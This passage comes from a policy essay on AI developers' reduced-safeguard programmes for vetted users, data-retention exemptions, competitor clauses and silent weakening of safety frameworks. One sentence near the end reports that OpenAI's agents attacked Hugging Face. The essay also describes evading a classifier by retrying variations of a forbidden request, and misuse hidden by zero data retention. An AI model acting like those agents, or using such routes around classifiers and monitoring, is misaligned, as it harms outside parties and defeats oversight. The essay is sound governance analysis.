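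Refusing did not ruin Anthropic either. The company says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, yet it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A developer with millions of other customers can afford to lose the Pentagon's business, but a small defence supplier that gets most of its revenue from the Pentagon would find it much harder to hold the same two lines.

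## Reduced safeguards for vetted companies and researchers

Private companies that want fewer safeguards usually complain that a safeguard stops legitimate work. They can't threaten a developer the way the Pentagon threatened Anthropic.

A request can reveal little about the person sending it, as a demonstration in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows. OpenAI asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, without giving a reason. GPT-5.5 refused under standard safeguards, but wrote the exploit and its instructions for a user with trusted access. When OpenAI then asked for an attack on a live website, GPT-5.5 with trusted access offered a safer check instead. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group of customers, built the attack and tried it on a vulnerable test server.

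OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, and didn't intend it to be much more capable. To tell a criminal from a bank's security team, an AI developer has to know who is asking and who owns the system being targeted.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* put ransomware and mass data theft in a category with almost no defensive use. Anthropic blocked both, even for vetted customers. It also blocked exploits and attack tools by default, but defenders could apply to have those blocks lifted.

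### From application to withdrawal

Suppose the bank from the earlier examples applies to Anthropic's programme on the terms in force in early December 2026, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out. An administrator applies once for the whole organisation, giving its legal name, address and registration number, and describing its security work. (An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.) The bank then chooses one of three tiers:

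| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, exploits and attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

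The bank wants exploits, so it needs Red Team Access. It must prove that it runs a serious security programme, for instance with a current security certificate, and name its testing team and the team's lead. It must also show that the team is competent and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. It also attests to protections such as background checks and phishing-resistant logins.

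These checks verify who a customer is better than how it uses the access. Anthropic can look up a certificate in a public register, but it mostly has to rely on the bank's assurance that every test is authorised. It enforces some conditions technically. For example, if the bank has more than 75 users in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose the reduced safeguards until the number falls.

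After approval, the bank's administrator turns on the reduced safeguards for chosen staff. The model will write exploits for them, but Anthropic still forbids denial-of-service attacks, extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. Safeguards in other fields, such as biology, stay on. By default, Anthropic stores the exchanges, and its staff can review those that an automated system flags.

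Anthropic can narrow or withdraw the bank's access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. It can only act on activity it can see, so the stored records are very important.

The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also listed reasons for rejecting applicants. One was the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access. Another was that the organisation mainly served military, intelligence or police customers, a more cautious position than Anthropic's own government contracts might suggest. The December edition omits the list, though Anthropic may still apply it.

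Reviews can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whose work was blocked one morning and who had approval within three hours, apparently because Anthropic could check the researcher's published work. That speed helps someone responding to an attack, but one case is little evidence of how thorough reviews usually are.

OpenAI's equivalent is now called Daybreak Trusted Access. According to OpenAI, its Blue tier is for defensive work and its Red tier is for authorised attacks, and individuals can normally apply only for Blue. A purchase or contract alone doesn't guarantee admission, and after approval an administrator must still enable the reduced refusals.

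Biologists have a similar problem. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable, the public version, passes questions about life-science research to Anthropic's Opus models. Members of the Life Sciences Verification Program can put those questions to Mythos instead, with safeguards designed for professional research. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, but did not say how many. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a programme for selected institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, and says the company considers their biosafety and security controls.

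### The test of equal assurance

Anthropic's October 2024 safety framework let trusted users have reduced safeguards only if the company set criteria for choosing those users and demonstrated that other controls gave an equivalent level of assurance. These controls could include vetting, secure access, monitoring, stored logs and a plan for responding to incidents.

This was a demanding test. If a classifier stops 95% of dangerous requests, vetting and monitoring would have to reduce the danger from approved users by about as much.

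The 2026 framework keeps the permission in its section on chemical and biological weapons, but it is harder to tell whether Anthropic still applies the test. In describing its two verification programmes, Anthropic lists most of the controls that the 2024 provision suggested, but doesn't compare their effect with that of the safeguards they replace. It may have made that comparison privately. The framework's wording also applies more directly to the life sciences programme than to the cyber one, for which the argument for equal assurance is by analogy.

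### What zero data retention hides

Controls suggested in 2024 included stored logs, which large customers have strongly opposed. Many of these customers have zero-data-retention terms, under which the developer doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. A hospital or law firm may need such terms to protect confidential records.

They also make some misuse much harder to find. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the classifier. After 300 attempts, the attacker has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the developer notices the pattern and closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance is 18%.

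A developer could catch this simple attack by counting blocked requests without keeping their text. Espionage spread over several weeks and accounts is harder to catch that way, because each request may look innocent until someone compares it with the others.

Anthropic at first did not offer reduced safeguards to organisations with zero data retention, and its April 2026 application form, *Cyber Use Case*, said they were not eligible for the Cyber Verification Program. In July they could join by setting up a separate workspace where Anthropic stored the data. Anthropic had also introduced a 30-day retention rule for its strongest models on 9 June, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements.

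Customers objected to the retention rule, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. Twelve weeks after it took effect, Anthropic announced that eligible customers could use Fable with zero retention until a replacement was ready. By October, organisations with this exemption could also use the Cyber Verification Program without retention. Under the December terms, this covers all the programme's models, for internal use.

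This arrangement is uncomfortably close to that of the imaginary laboratory whose two exceptions left it with neither a classifier nor monitoring. It is less extreme, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic. But classifiers block fewer of the customer's requests, and Anthropic has no stored record to search for patterns later.

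Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet let Anthropic's staff review automated safety flags, though the programme normally requires this review. Anthropic therefore admits to the programme only Bedrock customers who are exempt from data retention.

As of late November, the 30-day rule was still the default for Anthropic's strongest models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The temporary exemption covered Fable 5.2, and companies that built products on Claude could in some cases pass it on to their own business customers.

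The planned replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer will store the records in its own cloud account, and Anthropic's automated systems will search a rolling window of these records for signs of misuse. Any warnings will go to the customer, whose staff will investigate.

This should work well when a thief has stolen an employee's login, because the customer wants to catch the thief, but it works less well when the person misusing the model is the one who receives the warnings, or that person's boss.

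By the four-question test, the interim exemption looks like erosion, though it may be temporary. Protection is lower than in April or June, and the substitute wasn't generally available in early December. The new evidence also weighs against the exemption. When Anthropic announced it, the company reported that criminals had stolen or misused enterprise customers' credentials, and that such cases were hard to detect without monitoring. The change is at least easy to reverse, since Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw it.

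OpenAI faces the same conflict. In April 2026, it warned that customers with zero data retention might get limited access to its more permissive cyber models, Botcrawl reported. Its November terms for GPT-6 Cyber require those customers to set up a system called Private Safety Processing before using the model.

### Staged release in 2026

A developer can also use a list of approved customers to decide who gets a new model first. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it hadn't released to the public, so that they could find flaws in their own software. The project, called Glasswing, started with about 50 participants. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that they included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. In June Anthropic added 150 more, among them power, water and healthcare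 companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that the company was expanding its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

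In June the US government began to influence the lists. On 12 June it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't restrict the models to US citizens, so it disabled them worldwide, according to a law firm's account on Mondaq.

Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers, all approved by the Trump administration (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI did not name them and said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was choosing companies one by one without any law, process or oversight.

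The government lifted the export controls on 30 June. For the four days before that, approved customers could use Mythos 5, while nobody could use Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. This had some logic, since officials can check a short list of organisations more easily than the whole public. But the government had published no standard for choosing those organisations, so a rejected company had no clear way to contest the decision.

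OpenAI's terms for GPT-6 Astra set different levels of access to the same model. A Blue customer gets fewer refusals on older models, but gets standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra unless its organisation also has Red approval. GPT-6.2 Astra is stricter, because the user must have Red access enabled for the request itself. GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval in addition to Red. In this case, OpenAI narrowed the exception as its models improved.

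### How a list grows

Membership can grow quickly even when every new member qualifies. Glasswing's membership quadrupled in about two months. By October, Anthropic was also offering Mythos 5.1 to vetted individuals on its Pro and Max subscriptions. These individuals could get only Defense Access, while Glasswing members moved into the top tier without needing new approval for current models.

Each approved organisation can have many users. A hundred organisations that each filled their Red Team seats would have 7,500 approved users. Administrators can add staff without a new application if they belong to the approved team and meet the security requirements. Defense Access has no default limit on users, and on Anthropic's Team plans every user gets it.

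The staff who justified an approval may also leave. If Anthropic approves the bank because its red team has three well-known researchers, all three could be gone a year later. The December terms let Anthropic review a customer's access at any time, but they don't mention regular reviews. The bank's original 90-day exemption avoided this problem.

Resellers extend the reduced safeguards to people the developer may never have vetted. NopSec, a security vendor in the programme, says its platform can bypass Claude's default blocks on legitimate dual-use work. In October, Anthropic was accepting applications for managed services, in which a vetted firm's staff use Claude for a client and hand over only the finished work, but not yet for customer-facing products. By December, it was accepting defensive products if data retention was on and users couldn't direct the model or see its raw output.

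Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, and that someone who receives only a patch or a security alert can do much less harm. This is persuasive for most products, but less so for those that scan software the user doesn't own, since even a list of flaws shows an attacker where to start. Claude Security, Anthropic's own scanning product, is for code the customer owns. OpenAI's standard terms forbid extending access to outside customers, though it has a separate programme for partners.

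Commercial pressure clearly influenced the retention rule, but the rest of the record is mixed. As Anthropic admitted more people, it also replaced a single level of access with three, capped the upper tiers and announced tighter login requirements from 15 December. A programme could become safer as it grows if its controls also improve.

### How exceptions can protect the general rule

Supporters of these programmes can argue that the public gets stricter safeguards because professionals have separate access. By offering Fable 5.1 alongside Mythos 5.1, Anthropic can refuse exploits to the public without denying them to the bank. Vetting also makes misuse riskier for the user, because someone Anthropic removes can't regain the same access simply by opening another account under a false name.

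Restrictions on the public version have partly loosened anyway. In early June, CyberScoop reported that Anthropic would not release Mythos-class models to the public because the company lacked adequate safeguards. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, which used the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but blocked dual-use cyber work. Anthropic could fairly say that the new safeguards met its condition for public release.

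In September Anthropic went further with Fable 5.1, letting the public use it to look for software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them. Anthropic expected its cyber safeguards to intervene about 60% less often in an average coding session. Some of that drop came from correcting mistakes and some from allowing work it had previously blocked, so the figure doesn't measure how much protection changed.

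Defenders may also gain time. Anthropic started Glasswing so that defenders could repair flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers. Even a few months could matter, because attackers can't exploit a flaw that everyone has already repaired.

How much time they gain depends on how fast they can fix flaws. A joint report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop, warned that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm defenders in the near term by finding flaws faster than defenders could patch them. CyberScoop also reported that customers had used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That is good evidence that AI helps defenders, but it doesn't show that reducing safeguards helps them, because the product was running on a publicly available model at the time.

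### Data that could settle the question

Suppose reduced safeguards let defenders repair 500 flaws they would otherwise have missed, and attackers would have used 4% of those flaws, each against one victim. The programme has prevented 20 attacks. If it also causes five cases of misuse the classifier would have stopped, with one victim each, it is well worth having. But if each case of misuse reaches ten victims, the programme causes 50 attacks and prevents 20.

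To replace these invented figures, the developers would need to publish several real ones for each tier:

- how many organisations and people have access, and how many the developer has refused or removed
- how many cases of serious misuse it has confirmed, and whether the standard safeguards would have stopped them
- how much use takes place without stored records, because a low count of misuse means little where nobody can look for it
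- how many flaws customers repaired only because of the reduced safeguards, and how soon attackers could have found them with other tools

They could publish totals without naming a customer or describing an unrepaired flaw. High demand has delayed Anthropic's Red Team reviews, so the company may already be able to make a fair comparison between the flaws repaired by organisations it has approved and those repaired by similar organisations still waiting. This method would work poorly for serious misuse, which is probably too rare to measure among a few hundred customers.

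## Rewriting the general rules: competitor clauses and unannounced changes

Exemptions for vetted companies keep a safeguard in place for everyone else, but a developer that loosens its safety framework lowers the protection it has promised to the whole public. It can do this by publishing a new version, or by including a competitor clause in advance that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparable system with weaker safeguards.

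### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI included a competitor clause in its framework of April 2025. The clause applies if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this, it may lower the safeguards it requires in the same field, such as cybersecurity, but only if:

- it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
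- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to a sentence in OpenAI's announcement saying the company "may adjust our requirements". The next sentence listed conditions that rule out an unannounced change, but they are weaker than they look. OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than a rival's, but if the rival had none, a single poor filter would be enough. Only the condition about overall risk would then restrain OpenAI much. OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met, and it may know little about what the rival does in private.

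A rival's behaviour can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke the competitor clause. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards for an ordinary release, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create, among other factors. OpenAI's promise of public acknowledgement under the clause doesn't cover these reviews. However, the company also promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, so outsiders might still learn that rivals' models influenced a decision.

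Other developers have similar terms. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a release partly by how little risk it adds relative to competitors. Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so Meta could have argued that the threshold didn't apply if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model.

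### How the least careful developer can set the floor

Suppose three developers have protection levels of 10, 8 and 5, and a clause lets each drop to one point above its lowest rival. The first two may drop to 6, because their lowest rival is at 5. The third is already below both rivals, so the clause doesn't let it drop further. If the two more careful companies drop as far as they can, the levels become 6, 6 and 5, and those two have given up six points between them even though the third hasn't changed anything.

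The least careful developer therefore sets the floor for the others. If that developer fell from 5 to 2, the others could fall to 3. If it then rose to 7, a natural reading of OpenAI's condition would require them to go back up to 8 to stay ahead. However, OpenAI set no schedule for checking on the rival again.

The one-point margin does prevent an endless race downwards, because a developer bound by it can't undercut its rivals. With only the first two developers, at 10 and 8, the first could fall to 9 and the second couldn't fall at all. The lowest level falls only if some company has no such rule, or has one that lets it match or undercut its rivals.

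The fall from 10 to 6 does little harm if attackers can already get equally good help from the third developer's model, as in the earlier case of a rival with no exploit classifier. This is the best argument for competitor clauses. The argument is much weaker if the first developer has a better model, because attackers who couldn't get what they needed from the third developer's model can now try the first's. OpenAI's High level covers a range of capability, so a rival's model could be just inside it while OpenAI's was close to Critical. The condition about overall risk should prevent OpenAI from relaxing its safeguards then, if it applies the condition honestly.

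The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors use fewer safeguards. Stelling and colleagues report both this argument and the concern that relative standards let safeguards weaken across the whole industry, and suggest that companies may need some way to coordinate. Both sides could accept the three-developer example, but they disagree about whether the first developer can do any good by staying at 10.

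### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause on its own if it could not make its models safe enough. It described a collective action problem in which the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so a developer acting alone may do little good, or even some harm. If one paused while others continued without strong protections, it argued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

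Anthropic therefore divided its old commitments into two groups. It promises to carry out some measures whatever its rivals do, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The more ambitious ones became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it will promote but "cannot commit to following" alone. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, the old policy had presented some of these recommendations as unilateral commitments.

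*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how safety frameworks change, quotes the old and new wordings. Under the 2025 policy, if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause training until it had put that security in place and established that it was sufficient. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. The promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

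This changes what happens when Anthropic is unsure whether it has a lead. Suppose it can't make a dangerous model safe enough, and thinks there is an even chance that a rival is three months behind. The old rule would have required a pause, but the new promise doesn't, because Anthropic lacks clear evidence of a lead. Since AI companies keep their unreleased models secret, Anthropic may often be unsure. It also made some commitments that apply when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following the industry recommendations, which may be just as hard to establish.

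The earlier policy was less absolute than its reputation suggests. Stelling and colleagues point out that it already let Anthropic consider lowering its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones and the added risk would be small. Anthropic promised that in that case it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

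Anthropic had a reasonable case for the change. A pause by one company might only let a company that cares less about safety take the lead, and a promise the company would abandon under pressure can give the public false confidence. But Anthropic's rivals can use the same reasoning and cite Anthropic as a reason to continue development.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A fixed threshold can set off that alarm, because a test result triggers a protection the company has already specified. In the new policy, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic instead asks developers for strong arguments that their models are safe. Staff could easily come to judge each argument against the one they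 accepted for the previous model, much as NASA's reviewers compared new O-ring damage with old.

Anthropic kept some protection against this. Its new policy lists capability thresholds, including a fairly precise one for a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. Its regular Risk Reports give outsiders a chance to notice a change. The company also publishes goals for improving its safeguards, though it says these are "not hard commitments".

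By the four-question test, the rewrite eroded the pause commitment. Anthropic now promises less than it did originally, and describing a danger in a report doesn't stop anyone from training the model. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a forecast rather than new evidence about its models or safeguards. It could restore the pledge at any time, but that wouldn't help with models it had trained in the meantime. How much protection the public lost depends on whether Anthropic would ever have paused, which nobody outside the company can know. The new policy took effect during the Pentagon dispute, but Anthropic's stated reasons concern other developers.

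Anthropic had already weakened the pledge before 2026. In 2023 it promised to pause scaling or delay release whenever it couldn't comply with the safety procedures for a model's level. In the October 2024 version, it promised instead to "act promptly" to reduce the risk until it had the required safeguards, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision, whereas the 2026 change attracted attention because Anthropic explained it.

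### How Zhu measured silent revision

Zhu tried to find out how common such omissions are. The study covers the twelve developers that have published safety frameworks. Zhu collected every public version, along with whatever each company had published to explain its revisions. Seven of the companies had at least two versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve version pairs, each consisting of a framework and its successor, in four steps:

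1. Find each commitment in the old version and its counterpart in the new one. A commitment is any statement in which the company binds itself to a practice, from "must" down to "may".
2. Record whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Then look for new commitments.
3. Decide whether the change is material, meaning that it alters the commitment's scope, trigger, strength or consequence, who has to act, or what the company must disclose.
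4. Read only the company's own account of the revision, and ask whether a reader would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction.

A company can announce a change to its rules, announce it only in part, or leave it unannounced. Meta announced in its 2026 change log that its rule for high-risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft partially announced a change. It had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve months, but in its change log it mentioned only "adjusting the update cadence", not that the interval had doubled.

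In 2023, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to examine its models before release. By April 2025, it had replaced that promise with a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation, and it did not mention the change in any of the twelve items in its change log.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a reader could not identify from the company's account. Zhu calculates it in two ways, because people can reasonably disagree about cases like Microsoft's:

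- strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Eight of the twelve version pairs came with some account of the changes. These pairs contained 392 material changes, of which the companies announced 140, partially announced 134 and left 118 unmentioned. The strict rate is (134 + 118) ÷ 392, or 64%, and the lenient rate is 118 ÷ 392, or 30%.

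| Revision | Material changes | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) | Weakened or removed, among changes to existing commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2025 to 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, February to September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 to 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
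| Meta, 2025 to 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver (a South Korean internet company), 2024 to 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions in 2025 and 2026 | 88 | No account | No account | 65% |

xAI has no silent revision rate because it published no account of its revisions. The headline figures therefore leave out the company that explained least. If a reader counted all 88 of xAI's changes as silent, the strict rate would rise to about 71%.

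Even a long explanation could omit many changes. Anthropic's account of its 2026 rewrite ran to more than 14,000 words, the longest in the study, and covered the removal of the pause pledge thoroughly. But it left 58 of the 86 material changes unidentified on the strict reading and 27 on the lenient one. For example, Anthropic didn't disclose that it had dropped its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than its baseline.

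Companies also change their frameworks without issuing a new version. Zhu found nine files replaced under the same version label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname, but Meta's March 2025 replacement narrowed its framework from models that would match or exceed the leading ones to only those that would exceed them.

### DeepMind's lost "2x"

One of the clearest changes was to DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its February 2025 framework, DeepMind set the threshold at a model that could be used, or had been used, to make progress "substantially" faster than in 2020–2024, and gave "2x" as an example. In September it removed the example and the dates, so the threshold became progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". DeepMind said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu classifies the change as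 partially announced, so it counts as unannounced only under the strict definition.

The dates in the old example mattered as well as the number, because they fixed the baseline. Suppose AI progress gets 30% faster every year. After three years it is 2.2 times as fast as at the start (1.3³), which would clearly meet the old example. But it is only 1.3 times as fast as the year before, so a company that took "historical rates" to mean recent ones might never conclude that progress had accelerated substantially. DeepMind may not read the phrase this way, but the old text would have made that reading much harder to defend.

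DeepMind also dropped the words "can or" from "can or has been used". Read literally, the new threshold applies only after somebody has used a model to speed up research, when it may be too late to prepare.

xAI removed a number as well. Its rule for releasing a model had been a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie. In June 2026 it replaced this with a general procedure for judging whether risks are acceptable. The old standard was hardly demanding, since a model could have lied almost half the time and passed. Still, an outsider could have checked it, and can't check the new one in the same way.

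### Which way the changes went

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document. Such changes were the majority in nine of the twelve revisions. Companies also left weakenings unannounced more often than strengthenings (70% against 52% on the strict reading). The same pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes.

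Barkett and colleagues proposed a two-part test for normalised deviance. Zhu's figures are consistent with one part, the prediction that language will become more permissive, but they don't cover the other, which concerns what prompted the changes.

The 75% also excludes the 173 new commitments that companies added. If each counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up only 48% of all material changes. A new promise doesn't always make up for an old one, since a promise to publish a report can't replace a promise to stop training. But a reader who saw only the 75% might think the frameworks had simply shrunk. Zhu also counts a change that goes in both directions as a weakening. Leaving those changes out reduces the 75% to 70%.

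The gap between weakenings and strengthenings is less certain. On the lenient reading, companies left 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings unannounced, a difference that could easily be chance. They omitted the two at similar rates, but more often mentioned the general subject of a weakening without saying how the commitment had changed, as Microsoft did with its six-month interval.

Zhu suggests that this pattern fits organisations that like to show outsiders what they have added and say less about what they have loosened. Structural secrecy would explain why people writing a change log miss some changes, but not why they describe the unflattering ones less clearly. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything, and notes that the writers may just be enthusiastic about their new measures.

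### How far to trust the figures

Zhu is the study's only author, and no other person coded the changes independently. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and carried out the reliability checks, following rules Zhu had written. Their agreement shows that different models can apply the rules in much the same way, but it is weaker evidence that the rules are good. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. The findings about its revisions aren't especially favorable, which is mildly reassuring.

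The coders agreed closely about which changes were material and which direction they went. They agreed much less about whether a company had announced a change. On a sample of 50 commitments, agreement for two of the Claude models fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was over whether a change was announced or only partially announced.

The lenient rate also fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding that companies leave out a good deal is fairly safe, but it would be unwise to rely on the exact lenient figure.

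The result also depends on how finely one divides a framework. If a company rewrites a section containing ten commitments and announces only one of the changes, Zhu's main method counts the other nine as silent. When Zhu instead counted whole sections and treated a section as announced if the company had identified any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49%.

Zhu also didn't measure how fully banks or drug companies describe changes to their own safety rules, so 64% might be unusually high or ordinary. A developer can reasonably leave some changes out of a summary, because a list of 86 could bury the few that matter most, but that reason is stronger for a change to the wording of an audit plan than for a change to a promise to pause.

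### Adaptation or weakening

A weaker text doesn't always mean weaker protection. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. xAI and DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could compare versions.

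In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside testers attack its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give qualified testers or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases to "may notify". DeepMind had named three internal councils that oversaw its decisions, but later referred only to an "appropriate governance function". It had also said it would update its safety arguments as it learned more from testing, and changed this to say it might update them if monitoring after release made this seem necessary.

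Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company might strengthen its internal procedures while simplifying its public document, or discover that an early commitment was a poor one. DeepMind might have reorganised its councils and avoided names that would soon be out of date. But the companies hadn't given clear reasons, so outsiders couldn't easily tell adaptation from weakening, which also hurts companies that have adapted sensibly.

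They contrast these revisions with Anthropic's in February 2026, for which the company published extensive reasoning. Anthropic did explain its most important decision, so readers can argue with its reasons. But by Zhu's count, they would still have had to compare the two texts to find many of the smaller losses. When DeepMind revised its framework again in April 2026, it strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six, and it had the lowest strict rate in the study. But it clearly announced only eight of the strengthenings and none of the weakenings.

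### Framework texts and customer exceptions

Both studies examine the texts of safety frameworks, not exceptions for banks, laboratories or armed forces, so they don't show that exceptions caused the frameworks to weaken. Exceptions and weaker frameworks could have a common cause, such as competition, or be largely unrelated.

Exceptions could still have contributed. A developer that has exempted 60 banks from its exploit classifier may start to see the classifier as a nuisance and delete its promise to run one. To test this, researchers would need to know when each company granted its exceptions, in which fields, and whether it then weakened its general rules more in those fields than in others. The companies publish very little of this information. In its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic kept its promise on classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, even though its framework already allowed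 exemptions for trusted users in that field. This is slight evidence against a simple link between exceptions and weaker general rules.

Practice can also become stricter while the text stays the same. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework again before it had a model with Critical capability. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026, but *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 update. By then the company had tightened its safeguards, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing costs. In November OpenAI said that it now trained its most advanced models without live internet access and had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Researchers who compared only the published versions of the framework would have missed these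 improvements, and they would also miss a safeguard that a developer had quietly turned off.

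## Fixed release standards

Outsiders would find it easier to notice that a developer had turned off a safeguard if the developer had promised exactly what the safeguard must do, and for which users. A fixed release standard is a promise of that kind. An invented one for the exploit classifier could have four parts:

1. A measurable threshold: the standard applies to any model that breaks into at least 10 of 50 test networks.
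2. A stated consequence: the developer will not release such a model unless the classifier blocks at least 95% of exploit requests in a published test.
3. The same scope for every version: the public, enterprise and government models must all pass, and the only exceptions are those written into the standard.
4. A costly procedure for amendment: before loosening the standard, the developer needs a board vote, published reasons and a 90-day wait.

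A developer can easily evade a release standard if any part of it is missing. Without a numerical threshold, the developer can decide that a worrying model isn't quite dangerous enough to trigger the standard. If the standard doesn't specify what must happen when a model crosses the threshold, the developer can announce the crossing and release the model anyway. If it covers only the public version, the developer can comply while selling a model without safeguards to a military. And if the standard is easy to amend, the developer can rewrite the other parts when it is offered a large contract.

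Published frameworks have had some of these parts. xAI had a measurable limit on dishonesty but replaced it without publishing an account of the change. OpenAI states a consequence for models with High capability but decides for itself which safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic needs its board's approval to amend its framework, but a clause in its usage policy lets it write different terms for governments.

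### Why a developer might bind itself

Even a developer with good judgment may need a fixed release standard. The economics paper *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed how deciding each case on its merits can go wrong even when the decision-maker has good intentions and knows exactly what each decision will do.

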